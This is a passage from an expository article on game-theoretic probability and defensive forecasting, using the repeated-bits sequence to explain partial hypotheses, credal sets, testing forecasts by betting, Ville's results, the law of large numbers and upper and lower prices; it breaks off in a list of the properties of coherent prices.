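# Game-theoretic probability and defensive forecasting as frameworks for partial prediction

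## Hypotheses that predict only part of what happens

Game-theoretic probability is an approach to probability and statistics based on betting. It treats a forecast as a list of prices for uncertain payoffs. Anyone who doubts the forecast may bet at those prices, and a bettor who multiplies a small stake many times over without ever going into debt has produced evidence against the forecast. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk set out the theory in books published in 2001 and 2019. In defensive forecasting, which belongs to the same body of work, the forecaster studies a betting strategy in advance and chooses prices at which that strategy cannot profit. Neither method requires a price for everything, so both are useful for hypotheses that predict only a few quantities.

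A much-studied example of such a hypothesis is a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it:

$$00\;\;11\;\;00\;\;00\;\;11\;\;00\;\cdots$$

In the sequence $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the bits in odd positions follow no known rule. They might come from coin tosses, an encrypted file, or an opponent who picks them to make the forecaster fail. Each bit in an even position copies the one before it, so $x_{2k}=x_{2k-1}$ for every $k$.

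Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, remarked that every child would soon spot the pattern. He listed as an open problem whether Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, would too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the usual form of Solomonoff induction can fail to predict the copies. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, used the same sequence to motivate a general theory of partial hypotheses. That paper counts positions from 0, so its free bits are at even positions.

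Lattimore and colleagues admit that the puzzle looks esoteric, but reply that the same problem arises in character recognition. A program receives an image, predicts which letter it shows, and is given the right answer before the next image. A fairly simple rule probably links images to letters, but there is little reason to think that a simple rule, or even a computable one, generates the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier is simple, but any plausible probability distribution over films is extremely complicated, and it is not even clear what "plausible" would mean there. In both examples, the labels correspond to the copies and the inputs to the free bits.

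Believing the copying rule presumably means expecting a copy every time and having no expectation about the free bits. The rule seems easy to test, since a single mismatch refutes it and no pattern among the free bits should count for or against it. Forecasting is harder, because the usual kind of forecaster has to give a probability for every bit, including the free ones.

### Why one distribution says too much

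A probability measure $\mu$ on bit sequences assigns to each finite string $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$. The empty string gets probability 1, and the probability of any string divides between its two continuations: $\mu(x)=\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)$. Any function with these two properties fixes exactly one measure over infinite sequences. The conditional probability of the next bit $b$, once $x$ has appeared, is

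$$\mu(b\mid x)=\frac{\mu(xb)}{\mu(x)},$$

provided $\mu(x)$ is not zero.

Suppose someone who believes the copying rule picks the measure that treats each free bit as an independent toss of a fair coin. Then $\mu(00)=\mu(11)=\tfrac12$ and $\mu(01)=\mu(10)=0$. After a first bit of 1, the probability of another 1 is $\mu(11)/\mu(1)=\tfrac12/\tfrac12=1$, as the rule requires. After the pair 11, the probability of a 1 is $\mu(111)/\mu(11)=\tfrac14/\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, but the rule does not imply this value.

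Although people use a probability of one half to mean "no idea", assigning it to every free bit implies strong claims about the bits as a group. Under this measure, the first 1,000 free bits contain between 450 and 550 ones with probability above 99.8 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about the free bits has no grounds for that confidence. These claims also make the measure a poor test of the copying rule. If the first twenty free bits are all 0, which has a probability of about one in a million under the measure, any statistician would reject the measure even though the copying rule has not failed once.

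The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes a related objection to expressing a degree of belief as a single number. If someone's degree of belief that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 is 0.75, why is it not 0.75001? The objection is stronger in the repeated-bits example, because there is no evidence about the free bits, whereas there is relevant evidence about the climate and the dispute is over how many decimal places it supports.

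A Bayesian can average many measures, using weights that shift with the data, but the average is still one measure and still assigns a probability to every free bit. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on a successor to Kosoy's theory, gives an example of how badly this can go. A forecaster assumes a coin of unknown bias and starts with all biases equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecaster gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ on the next toss, by Laplace's rule of succession. Now let the outcomes come in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the first four blocks there have been 5 heads in 15 tosses, so the forecaster gives tails a probability of $11/17$, about 0.65, just as a run of 16 heads begins. The same error recurs at the end of every block, with the probability given to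 the wrong outcome settling near two thirds, and the forecaster never recovers for good.

If the free bits behave like that, a forecaster with the copying rule built in will still predict the copies correctly, but one that has to learn the rule from hypotheses that also describe the free bits is worse off. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the classical guarantee for Solomonoff induction bounds the total error by the length of the shortest program for the whole data source. In the film example, that program has to generate the films as well as the labels. The guarantee for a short rule can therefore be uselessly weak merely because the rule's inputs are complicated.

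### A set of distributions, and what it prices

The alternative is to keep every measure that agrees with the rule, without choosing among them. We need a few betting terms to state exactly what we commit to by adopting this set.

A gamble is a payoff that depends on an outcome not yet known. A simple one pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Its expectation is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the probability of a 1 is 0.7, the expectation is $0.7\times1+0.3\times0=0.7$. A forecaster who announces 0.7 can offer to sell the gamble at that price. The buyer then gains 0.3 if the bit is 1 and loses 0.7 if it is 0. At any price $p$, the buyer's gain is $1-p$ if the bit is 1 and $-p$ if it is 0. If 0.7 is the right probability, the buyer's average gain is $0.7\times0.3-0.3\times0.7=0$, and the bet is fair. If the true probability is 0.9, the average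 gain is $0.9\times0.3-0.1\times0.7=0.2$ per bet, so a buyer who keeps betting can expect to make more and more money at the forecaster's expense.

For the repeated bits, the set of measures that agree with the rule is

$$M=\{\mu:\ \mu(x_{2k}=x_{2k-1})=1\ \text{ for every } k\ge1\}.$$

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, writes sets of this kind as bounds on the next bit. For each history $\sigma$ there is a lower bound $l(\sigma)$ and an upper bound $u(\sigma)$, and a measure belongs to the set if

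$$l(\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)\le\mu(\sigma1)\le u(\sigma)\,\mu(\sigma)$$

at every history. When a copy is due, both bounds equal the last bit, so the interval for the probability of a 1 shrinks to a single point. When a free bit is due, the bounds are 0 and 1.

The fair-coin measure above belongs to $M$, and so does the measure under which every bit is certain to be 1. For every sequence that obeys the rule, $M$ contains the measure that gives that sequence probability 1, so a believer in $M$ does not claim that the free bits are random. Kosoy allows an adversary to choose the true measure from $M$ in response to the forecasts.

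A set also carries more information than a list of intervals. Suppose two tickets are sold before the first bit appears. Ticket A pays 1 if the first bit is 1, and ticket B pays 1 if the second bit is 0. Across the members of $M$, the expectation of each ticket ranges from 0 to 1. But every member gives the pair an expectation of exactly 1, because the two bits are equal and so exactly one ticket pays. The two intervals alone omit this copying rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise cautions that its upper and lower summaries of a set of probabilities do not fully represent the belief.

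The set $M$ is convex, meaning that any mixture of two of its members is also a member. Suppose one measure gives only zeros and another only ones. Mixing them half-and-half is equivalent to tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose which measure to follow. The first two bits are then 00 with probability $\tfrac12$ and 11 with probability $\tfrac12$, so the copies are still perfect. In general, $M$ is convex because Kusum's inequalities are linear in $\mu$, so if two measures satisfy them, every mixture does too.

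Many hypotheses are not convex. For example, "the probability of heads on this toss is either 0.25 or 0.75" excludes 0.5, which is an equal mixture of the two. Adding the mixtures does little harm when only the range of prices matters, because a gamble's expectation under a mixture always lies between its expectations under the components, so the highest and lowest values don't change. But adding mixtures can lose independence between tosses. "Independent tosses of some coin" is a sensible hypothesis about a whole sequence, yet mixing two coins with different biases gives a process whose tosses are not independent, because early tosses carry information about which coin is in use.

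Statisticians and philosophers call a set like $M$ a credal set, usually requiring it to be closed (to contain its own limits) as well as convex. Kosoy calls a convex set of measures over whole sequences an incomplete model. Such a model can partly constrain every step instead of alternating between certainty and ignorance. Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires each to have probability at least 0.1 at every step. This fits any process seen through a sensor that, with probability 0.3, reports one of the three values at random.

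The copying rule can also be noisy, with each copy correct with probability 0.9 regardless of what came before. A single mismatch then no longer refutes the rule. But all the measures in the new set give the same expected number of mismatches, even though they differ on the free bits, and under each of them the chance of more than 20 mismatches in the first 100 copies is below one in a thousand. A statistician can therefore test the rule without assuming anything about the free bits. Some partial hypotheses are harder to test, because the measures in the set may give different probabilities to the event that a tester would like to use.

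### Where the truth lies

Learning theory sorts prediction problems by how the truth relates to the forecaster's hypotheses. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem*, precisely defines two settings for a set $C$ of measures. In the realizable setting, some member of $C$ generates the data, and the forecaster wants one predictor whose probabilities approach the true ones whichever member it is. In the unrealizable setting, anything may generate the data, and the forecaster wants to do at least as well in the long run as every member of $C$.

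Ryabko also defines an intermediate problem, in which the true process may lie outside $C$ but some member of $C$ predicts it well. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) calls this the middle case. Markov chains, in which the next outcome depends only on the current state, illustrate how it differs from the other problems. A forecaster may know that the data come from a Markov chain. More often, the forecaster only believes that some Markov chain would predict the data well, as in the middle case. Or the forecaster may know nothing and want to exploit any Markov-like structure in the data.

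Ryabko proves that the three problems coincide if the forecaster must get the probabilities of all future events right, however remote. They differ if the forecaster only needs to make good one-step forecasts on average. One predictor can then learn every stationary process (one whose statistical laws do not change over time) when the data are stationary, but no predictor can do as well as every stationary rival on arbitrary data.

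The repeated bits fit neither of the extreme settings well. They are realizable only if the list contains the true law of the free bits, and there may be no such law that anyone can find. Ryabko notes that for any predictor, there is a sequence in which the predictor gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most one half. An opponent can choose the free bits this way forever while still making every copy match the bit it repeats.

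The unrealizable setting allows such an opponent, but its guarantee compares only total losses over the whole sequence. A predictor that beats its rivals on the free bits may therefore do worse than they do on the copies and still meet the guarantee. One fix is the sleeping-experts setting from online learning, which lets rivals abstain on some rounds and compares losses only on the rounds where they predict. Kosoy acknowledges that this handles the repeated bits if the goal is only to predict the next bit. It does not handle forecasts of the whole future, or a hypothesis such as "the next observation is an odd number", which restricts every observation without fully determining any of them.

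In Ryabko's middle case, each member of $C$ is a complete predictor. In Kosoy's own setting, which Kosoy calls partially realizable, each hypothesis is instead a set of measures. The truth is assumed to belong to at least one of these sets, but it can lie anywhere in that set. Kosoy proves that a suitable forecaster's predictions then converge to the set. In the example of the repeated bits, this means the forecaster learns to predict the copies, with no guarantee about the free bits. The unrealizable setting guarantees only how well the forecaster does compared with its rivals.

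This assumption is much easier to believe than full realizability. Kosoy argues that a forecaster is always more complex than any hypothesis it contains, so full realizability requires a world simpler than the forecaster. But a world of any complexity can have simple features. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa give "every other bit is a 0" as an example of a property a forecaster might hope to learn when it can't learn the whole environment. If none of the sets on the list contains the truth, however, the guarantee does not apply. A forecaster can always make the assumption true by listing the set of all measures, but it will learn nothing from that set. A useful set must be small enough to be informative and large enough to contain the truth.

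Such hypotheses leave several questions open. One is what a partial forecast commits the forecaster to. Somebody who accepts the copying rule has priced tickets A and B together without pricing either alone, and there ought to be a general way to work out which other gambles now have prices, or at least bounds. Another is when the data refute a partial forecast, since the data may be more surprising under some measures in the set than under others. A third is how to choose forecasts that survive the tests, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before picking the next bit. The last is how to make decisions with a partial forecast. If the payoff of a decision depends on the free bits, the copying rule alone gives no expected value to maximise, and the decision-maker needs some other way to choose.

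## Testing forecasts by betting against them

Anyone who can bet on the quantities a forecast covers can test it, even if it leaves everything else open. The test is a game with three players. Forecaster announces prices, Skeptic bets at those prices, and Reality decides the outcomes. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a version for yes-or-no outcomes. Skeptic starts with capital $K_0=1$, and round $n$ goes as follows:

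1. Reality announces a signal $x_n$, which can be any information at all.
2. Forecaster announces a number $p_n$ between 0 and 1. This is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is 1 and nothing if it is 0.
3. Skeptic announces $s_n$, the number of tickets to buy. Fractions are fine, and a negative number means selling.
4. Reality announces the outcome $y_n$, either 0 or 1.

Skeptic's capital then becomes

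$$K_n=K_{n-1}+s_n(y_n-p_n).$$

All three players see every move. Skeptic must choose stakes that cannot make the capital negative, whatever Reality does next. Skeptic can lose at most $sp$ by buying $s$ tickets at price $p$, and at most $s(1-p)$ by selling them, so the maximum loss on the chosen bet must not exceed the current capital.

The repeated bits fit this protocol if the signal $x_n$ is the $n$th free bit and $y_n$ is its copy. Under the noisy rule, each copy is correct with probability 0.9, so Forecaster announces 0.9 after a free bit of 1 and 0.1 after a free bit of 0. Suppose Skeptic suspects that the copies are wrong more than 10% of the time.

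| Round | Signal $x$ | Price $p$ | Stake $s$ | Outcome $y$ | Change $s(y-p)$ | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | +2.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | −10 | 1 | −1.0 | 2.5 |

In round 1 Skeptic sells two tickets for 0.9 each, the copy is correct, and Skeptic pays out 1 on each. In round 2 Skeptic buys three tickets for 0.3 in total, the copy fails, and the tickets pay 3. Skeptic loses the third bet, but a mismatch would have paid 9. Nobody has bet on the free bits, because Forecaster never priced them.

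Under the exact copying rule, Forecaster would announce 1 or 0 instead. Skeptic cannot lose money by selling tickets at a price of 1, and so can sell enough of them to make any desired profit from a single mismatch. This matches the earlier observation that one mismatch refutes the exact rule.

### Why capital measures evidence

Shafer (2019) argues in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* that multiplying the money one risks is the best evidence one can have against a probability forecast. The bettor chooses the bet before the outcome is known, at a price the forecaster considers fair. A large profit might still be luck, and Shafer sees it as an advantage of bets that everybody knows this. The sums can be tiny or imaginary, because the bet is only meant to make a point.

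Capital also has a meaning in ordinary statistics. Suppose Skeptic thinks the right probability is $q$ rather than $p$, and stakes

$$s=K\,\frac{q-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The capital is then multiplied by $q/p$ if the outcome is 1 and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it is 0. These factors are likelihood ratios, the outcome's probability under Skeptic's view divided by its probability under Forecaster's. Every stake that Skeptic can afford corresponds to some $q$, even if Skeptic didn't have one in mind. In round 1 above, selling two tickets amounted to $q=0.72$, so the correct copy multiplied the capital by $0.72/0.9=0.8$.

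A conventional significance test at the 5 per cent level is a special case of testing by betting. The statistician pays 1 for a ticket that is worth 20 if the data fall in the rejection region and nothing otherwise. A p-value is harder to interpret as a bet. Someone who reports a p-value of 0.001 has not multiplied their money by 1,000, because they chose the winning bet after seeing the data.

How much capital counts as strong evidence against Forecaster is a matter of convention. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests using the scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed for comparing hypotheses. On this scale, capital above 10 is strong evidence against Forecaster and capital above 100 is decisive. Capital between 1 and about 3.16, such as the 2.5 in the example, is "not worth more than a bare mention".

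These readings depend on Skeptic never going into debt. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss at even odds and stop at the first win. Starting with a stake of 1, the gambler has a 1,023/1,024 chance of winning 1 within ten rounds, but will lose 1,023 if all ten bets fail. Finishing ahead this way is not evidence against the odds. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) therefore forbids raising fresh money during a test. It also forbids reporting only the successful tests out of several.

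Shafer's 2019 paper uses an example to show why selective reporting matters. A scientist tests twenty factors at the 5 per cent level, and only the last test succeeds. If she bet \$1 on each test, she has spent \$20 and won \$20, so her money has not grown. But if she had carried her capital forward from each bet to the next, and the first nineteen bets had each returned slightly more than she staked, the product of the returns could be respectable evidence.

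### Small probabilities and large winnings

Two results connect this way of testing with the usual one, in which a statistician names in advance an event that is very unlikely under a probability measure $P$ and rejects $P$ if the event happens.

One of them, which Vovk and colleagues call validity, protects a good forecaster. Suppose Reality's outcomes follow $P$ and Forecaster announces the conditional probabilities that $P$ gives. Then, whatever strategy Skeptic uses,

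$$P\big(K_n\ge C\ \text{for some } n\big)\le \frac1C .$$

To see why, suppose Skeptic stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $C$. Every bet is fair under $P$, so the average capital is still 1 after any number of rounds. Capital is never negative, so the cases in which it has reached $C$ contribute at least $C$ times their probability to that average, and their probability is therefore at most $1/C$. This gives Skeptic at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 against a correct forecaster, even if the game never ends and Skeptic decides when to stop.

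The converse is universality, and its central idea dates from 1654. *How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) describes a problem that Pascal and Fermat discussed in their letters that year. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles and have to stop early, when Peter needs one more point to win and Paul needs two. Fermat counted four equally likely outcomes for two more rounds. Paul wins the prize in only one of them, so Fermat gave him a quarter of it, 16 pistoles. Pascal worked backwards. If Paul wins the next round, the players are level and his position is worth 32 pistoles. He now has an even chance of 32 or nothing, which is worth 16.

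Pascal's calculation also gives a betting strategy. Paul can stake 16 pistoles on the next round and, if he wins, stake the resulting 32 on the one after. If he wins both rounds, which has probability 1/4, he ends with 64 pistoles, 4 times what he started with. Otherwise he ends with nothing.

In the 1930s the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that something similar works for every event. If $P(A)<\epsilon$, Skeptic has a strategy that raises the capital above $1/\epsilon$ and keeps it there whenever $A$ happens. For an event that a fixed number of rounds will settle, Skeptic plays like Paul and keeps the capital equal to

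$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{outcomes so far})}{P(A)}.$$

This capital starts at 1 and finishes at $1/P(A)$ if $A$ happens and at 0 if it does not. If an event depends on the whole infinite sequence, Skeptic covers it with a list of events that are each settled in finite time and whose probabilities add up to less than $\epsilon$, and divides the capital among bets on them. If $P(A)=0$, Skeptic can combine such strategies so that the capital tends to infinity when $A$ happens.

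Any test that rejects $P$ because of an improbable event can thus be turned into a bet. But the result guarantees only that a suitable strategy exists. If Skeptic stays poor, the forecasts may be good, or Skeptic may have looked for the wrong fault.

### What choosing rounds cannot detect

Ville was responding to an earlier theory that also used gambling. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that probability theory should study infinite sequences he called collectives. In a collective of 0s and 1s, the frequency of 1s approaches a limit, and it approaches the same limit in any infinite subsequence picked out by a selection rule, which includes or excludes each bit based only on the bits before it. The sequence 101010… is not a collective, because taking every other bit, starting with the first, gives only 1s. In betting terms, a selection rule corresponds to a gambler who chooses which rounds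 to play but cannot vary the stakes.

No sequence can pass every conceivable selection rule, so Abraham Wald restricted the theory to a countable list of rules and proved that collectives then exist. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain his construction for a finite list and a limiting frequency of one half. Wald grouped the positions according to which rules would select them and, within each group, wrote 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Ones therefore have the right frequency in every group, and since each rule selects whole groups, they also have the right frequency among the terms it selects. For an infinite list, Wald introduced the rules one at a time, at long intervals.

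Since each group starts with a 1, the 0s never outnumber the 1s in the resulting sequence, and the frequency of 1s approaches one half from above. No list of rules can exclude this pattern. A fair coin produces it with probability zero, because its frequency of 1s keeps crossing one half.

Skeptic can exploit the imbalance simply by buying two tickets at price $\tfrac12$ in every round, which gains 1 when the bit is 1 and loses 1 when it is 0. The capital is then always 1 plus the lead of the 1s over the 0s, so in this sequence it never falls below 1. It also grows without limit if the list contains, for every whole number $k$, the rule "take the next bit whenever the 1s lead by exactly $k$". If the lead did not tend to infinity, there would be a lowest value $k$ to which it returned infinitely often. From some point on, a 1 would follow every return to $k$, so the rule for $k$ would select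 almost only 1s, which cannot happen in a collective. The lead and Skeptic's capital must therefore tend to infinity, although the frequency of 1s still converges to one half.

In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), written in 1955, Ville recalls looking for a bettor who could profit from the much vaguer information that the frequency approaches one half from one side, without knowing which side or when this starts. Skeptic can do this by dividing the capital among versions of the strategy above for each direction and for different sizes of early loss.

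The idea did not catch on at first. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand it. Wald complained that critics who had said collectives excluded too many sequences now said they excluded too few, and he doubted that every such property mattered as much as the convergence of frequencies. In practice he had a point, since no finite record can show that a frequency approaches its limit from one side for ever. The more practical advantage of betting is that it gives a number after every round, whereas von Mises's axioms concern only limits.

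### The law of large numbers as a betting strategy

The law of large numbers is usually a theorem that the average of random outcomes almost certainly comes close to the average of their probabilities in the long run. In the betting game, it becomes a theorem about what Skeptic can do, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Vovk and colleagues use the following version.

Fix a small number $\epsilon$, at most $\tfrac12$, and let Skeptic always buy $s_n=\epsilon K_{n-1}$ tickets. Each round multiplies the capital by $1+\epsilon(y_n-p_n)$, so

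$$K_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\epsilon(y_i-p_i)\bigr).$$

No factor is negative, so Skeptic never goes into debt. Now suppose the capital never exceeds some number $C$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\bigl(1+\epsilon(y_i-p_i)\bigr)\le\ln C .$$

For any $t$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, $\ln(1+t)\ge t-t^2$. Putting $t=\epsilon(y_i-p_i)$, and using the fact that $(y_i-p_i)^2$ is at most 1, we get

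$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)-\epsilon^2 n\le\ln C,$$

and dividing by $\epsilon n$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\le\frac{\ln C}{\epsilon n}+\epsilon .$$

The left side is the average amount by which the outcomes exceed the forecasts. As $n$ grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, so this average cannot stay much above $\epsilon$ unless Skeptic's capital exceeds $C$.

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a tighter limit but takes more rounds to become useful. With $C=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 0.15 after 1,000 rounds and 0.105 after 10,000. With $\epsilon=0.02$, it is a nearly useless 0.25 after 1,000 rounds but 0.043 after 10,000. Profits can be much larger than the bound suggests. If Forecaster always announces 0.5 and 600 of the first 1,000 outcomes are 1, a Skeptic with $\epsilon=0.2$ gains 10 per cent of its capital on every 1 and loses 10 per cent on every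 0, which multiplies its capital by more than three million.

So far Skeptic profits only when the forecasts are too low. To also catch forecasts that are too high, Skeptic puts half the money in a second account that sells tickets, with $-\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$. If the total stays below $C$, neither account has grown by more than a factor of $2C$. The same argument then bounds the average error in both directions, with an extra $\ln 2$ in the numerator.

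Skeptic forces the average error to zero by using the values $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on for $\epsilon$ at the same time. The pair of accounts that uses $\epsilon=2^{-k}$ gets a share $2^{-k}$ of the initial capital. If the total stays below $C$, each account in that pair has grown by a factor of less than $2^{k+1}C$. This bound is fixed for each $k$, so the long-run average error is at most $2^{-k}$ in size. Since this holds for every $k$, the average error tends to zero.

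Ville had a different strategy for the special case in which the price never changes. After $r$ ones in $n$ rounds, Skeptic puts a fraction $(r+1)/(n+2)$ of the capital on 1 and the rest on 0. This is Laplace's rule of succession, now in the hands of the bettor rather than the forecaster. At a constant price of one half, the capital after $n$ rounds is

$$K_n=2^n\,\frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

With 70 ones in 100 rounds this comes to about 427. With 60 ones it is only 0.91, so Skeptic has lost money, although a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.057. Skeptic started without knowing the direction or size of any bias, and lost money on some bets while learning them. The strategy does well over long sequences, and Ville used it to show that the error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, up to a constant factor.

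### What the game leaves out

This proof of the law of large numbers does not require Reality to be random. Reality moves last, after seeing both the price and the stake, and may even conspire with Forecaster. Together they can keep Skeptic from becoming rich, but only by keeping the average error small. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) adds that such results do not even require the data to come from any kind of process. To predict that the average error will be small, one must also assume that Skeptic will not become rich, which is a betting form of Cournot's principle.

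Forecaster does not need a probability measure either. A measure on twenty binary outcomes must include a forecast for each of the 1,048,575 histories that could precede one of them, whereas the game uses only the twenty forecasts that Forecaster makes. Shafer (2019) imagines a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each morning whether to forecast rainfall or the temperature at ten o'clock. No probability measure describes what this person would have announced in other circumstances, but a sceptic who turns \$1 into \$1,000 over a year or two by betting against the forecasts has still shown that they are bad. In *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting*, Kumon, Li, Takemura and colleagues (2012) bet against the Japan Meteorological Agency's probabilities of rain, and their strategy performed well.

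The signals need no probabilities. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla point out that many scientific theories work this way. Genetics gives probabilities for a child's genes once the parents are known, but not for which couple will have the next child. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for a measurement only after someone has decided what to measure. We can describe such a theory as the set of all probability measures that agree with it, like the set $M$ for the repeated bits. Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla find this philosophically awkward, because it is unclear what it means to say that the signals follow a completely unspecified probability law. In the game, Forecaster makes no claim about the signals, and Skeptic has nothing to bet on until they appear.

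The protocols in Shafer and Vovk's two books, *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), also allow Forecaster to offer fewer bets than a full probability distribution would provide. For example, the outcome might be any number between 0 and 1, and Forecaster might announce only a price for a ticket that pays that number. Skeptic can then test whether the outcomes are too high or too low on average compared with the prices, but cannot bet directly on how widely the outcomes vary.

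## Upper and lower prices when only some quantities are forecast

A forecast of a few quantities also restricts the prices of many others, because a bettor can combine the bets on offer to imitate payoffs that Forecaster did not forecast. The upper and lower prices of a payoff $X$ show how tightly its price is restricted.

The upper price of $X$ is the smallest starting capital from which Skeptic can be certain of finishing with at least $X$, whatever Reality does. Let $G$ be the total gain from a betting strategy. It depends on the path, meaning the complete sequence of Reality's moves. De Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise Probability Trees*, write Shafer and Vovk's definition as

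$$\overline{E}(X)=\inf\{\alpha:\ \alpha+G\ge X\ \text{on every path, for some strategy}\}.$$

The definition uses inf, the greatest lower bound, rather than a minimum because Skeptic may be able to succeed with any capital above some number but not with that number itself.

The lower price, $\underline{E}(X)=-\overline{E}(-X)$, is the largest debt that someone who owns $X$ can be sure of repaying at the end, with the help of suitable bets along the way. Anyone who sells $X$ for more than the upper price can therefore guarantee a profit, and so can anyone who buys it for less than the lower price. At prices between the two, the forecast alone doesn't determine whether a trade is good. Walley, whose theory comes up later, interprets the upper and lower prices as one person's selling and buying prices.

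If $X$ is a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, its upper price is the event's upper probability. An upper probability of 0.01 means that Skeptic can turn 1 into an amount as close to 100 as desired whenever the event happens. Small probabilities still correspond to large winnings, as before, but this no longer requires a probability for everything.

### One priced mean and three possible outcomes

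Suppose the outcome $y$ is 0, 1 or 2, and Forecaster announces only its mean, which is 1. Skeptic can then buy or sell tickets that pay $y$ at a price of 1 each, so a stake of $s$ tickets gains $s(y-1)$. Skeptic cannot bet directly on whether $y$ will be 2.

To cover a ticket that pays 1 if $y=2$, a starting capital $\alpha$ and a stake $s$ must satisfy one condition for each outcome:

$$\alpha-s\ge0,\qquad \alpha\ge0,\qquad \alpha+s\ge1.$$

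Adding the first and last conditions gives $2\alpha\ge1$, so the capital must be at least $\tfrac12$. A capital of $\tfrac12$ with a stake of $\tfrac12$ is enough, because it becomes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(y-1)$, which is 0, $\tfrac12$ or 1. The upper price is therefore $\tfrac12$. The lower price is 0, because Reality can choose $y=1$, and then the ticket pays nothing and no bet on the mean gains anything.

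We can check this against the probability distributions that agree with the forecast. A distribution on 0, 1 and 2 has mean 1 exactly when 0 and 2 are equally likely, so the probabilities are $p$, $1-2p$ and $p$ for some $p$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The probability of a 2 ranges over the same interval that the betting argument gave. Other payoffs work the same way:

| Payoff | Lower price | Upper price | Capital that covers it |
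|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $y=0$ | 0 | 1/2 | $\tfrac12-\tfrac12(y-1)$ |
| 1 if $y=1$ | 0 | 1 | 1, with no bet |
| 1 if $y=2$ | 0 | 1/2 | $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(y-1)$ |
| 1 if $y\ge1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1, with no bet |
| $y^2$ | 1 | 2 | $2+2(y-1)$ |

Now let the game last two rounds, with the mean priced at 1 each time, and consider a ticket that pays 1 if both outcomes are 2. Skeptic starts with $\tfrac14$ and uses it to buy a quarter of the first outcome at price 1. If that outcome is 2, Skeptic has $\tfrac12$ and buys half of the second outcome, which pays 1 if the second outcome is also 2. If the first outcome is anything else, the ticket is worthless and Skeptic stops. The upper price is therefore at most $\tfrac14$. It can't be lower, because if independent fair coin tosses set each outcome to 0 or 2, the mean is 1 in both rounds, as forecast, and the probability of two 2s is $\tfrac14$.

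The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but the upper price of a sum can be less than the sum of the upper prices. In the table, the tickets on $y=1$ and $y=2$ have upper prices of 1 and $\tfrac12$, but the two tickets together pay 1 if $y\ge1$, which costs only 1 to cover. Covering each ticket separately costs $\tfrac32$ because it allows for two worst cases that cannot both occur. The worst case for the first ticket is that the outcome is always 1, and the worst case for the second is that it is never 1.

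A combination of payoffs can have an exact price even when the individual payoffs do not. Buying the ticket on 2 and selling the one on 0 gives a payoff of 1, 0 or −1, which equals $y-1$, and Forecaster has priced that at 0. The forecast therefore makes 0 and 2 equally likely but does not determine how likely either is.

The same is true of the repeated bits. Ticket A is on the first bit and ticket B is on its copy. Each has a lower price of 0 and an upper price of 1, but the pair has an exact price of 1 because Skeptic can bet on the copy once the first bit is known.

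### Coherence and its consequences

These calculations would be useless if Skeptic could make money without risk. Suppose that Forecaster, besides pricing the mean at 1, offers to trade the ticket on $y=2$ at 0.7. Skeptic sells one such ticket and buys half a ticket on $y$. The combined gain is 0.2 if the outcome is 0 or 2, and 0.7 if it is 1. By scaling up this trade, Skeptic can guarantee any profit, and so could cover any bounded payoff from any starting capital, however negative, which means that every such payoff would have an upper price of minus infinity.

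De Cooman and Hermans call a protocol coherent if, whatever bet Skeptic makes in any situation, Reality has a reply that leaves Skeptic no better off. They also require that Skeptic be allowed to add bets together and multiply them by any non-negative number. The example stays coherent if Forecaster trades the ticket on 2 at any price from 0 to $\tfrac12$, so the interval is also the range of prices Forecaster is still free to announce. A price of 0.3, for instance, would fix the probabilities of the three outcomes at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

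In a coherent protocol with these rules, prices have the following properties for bounded payoffs:

- The lower price is never above the upper price, and both lie between the smallest and largest possible payoffs.
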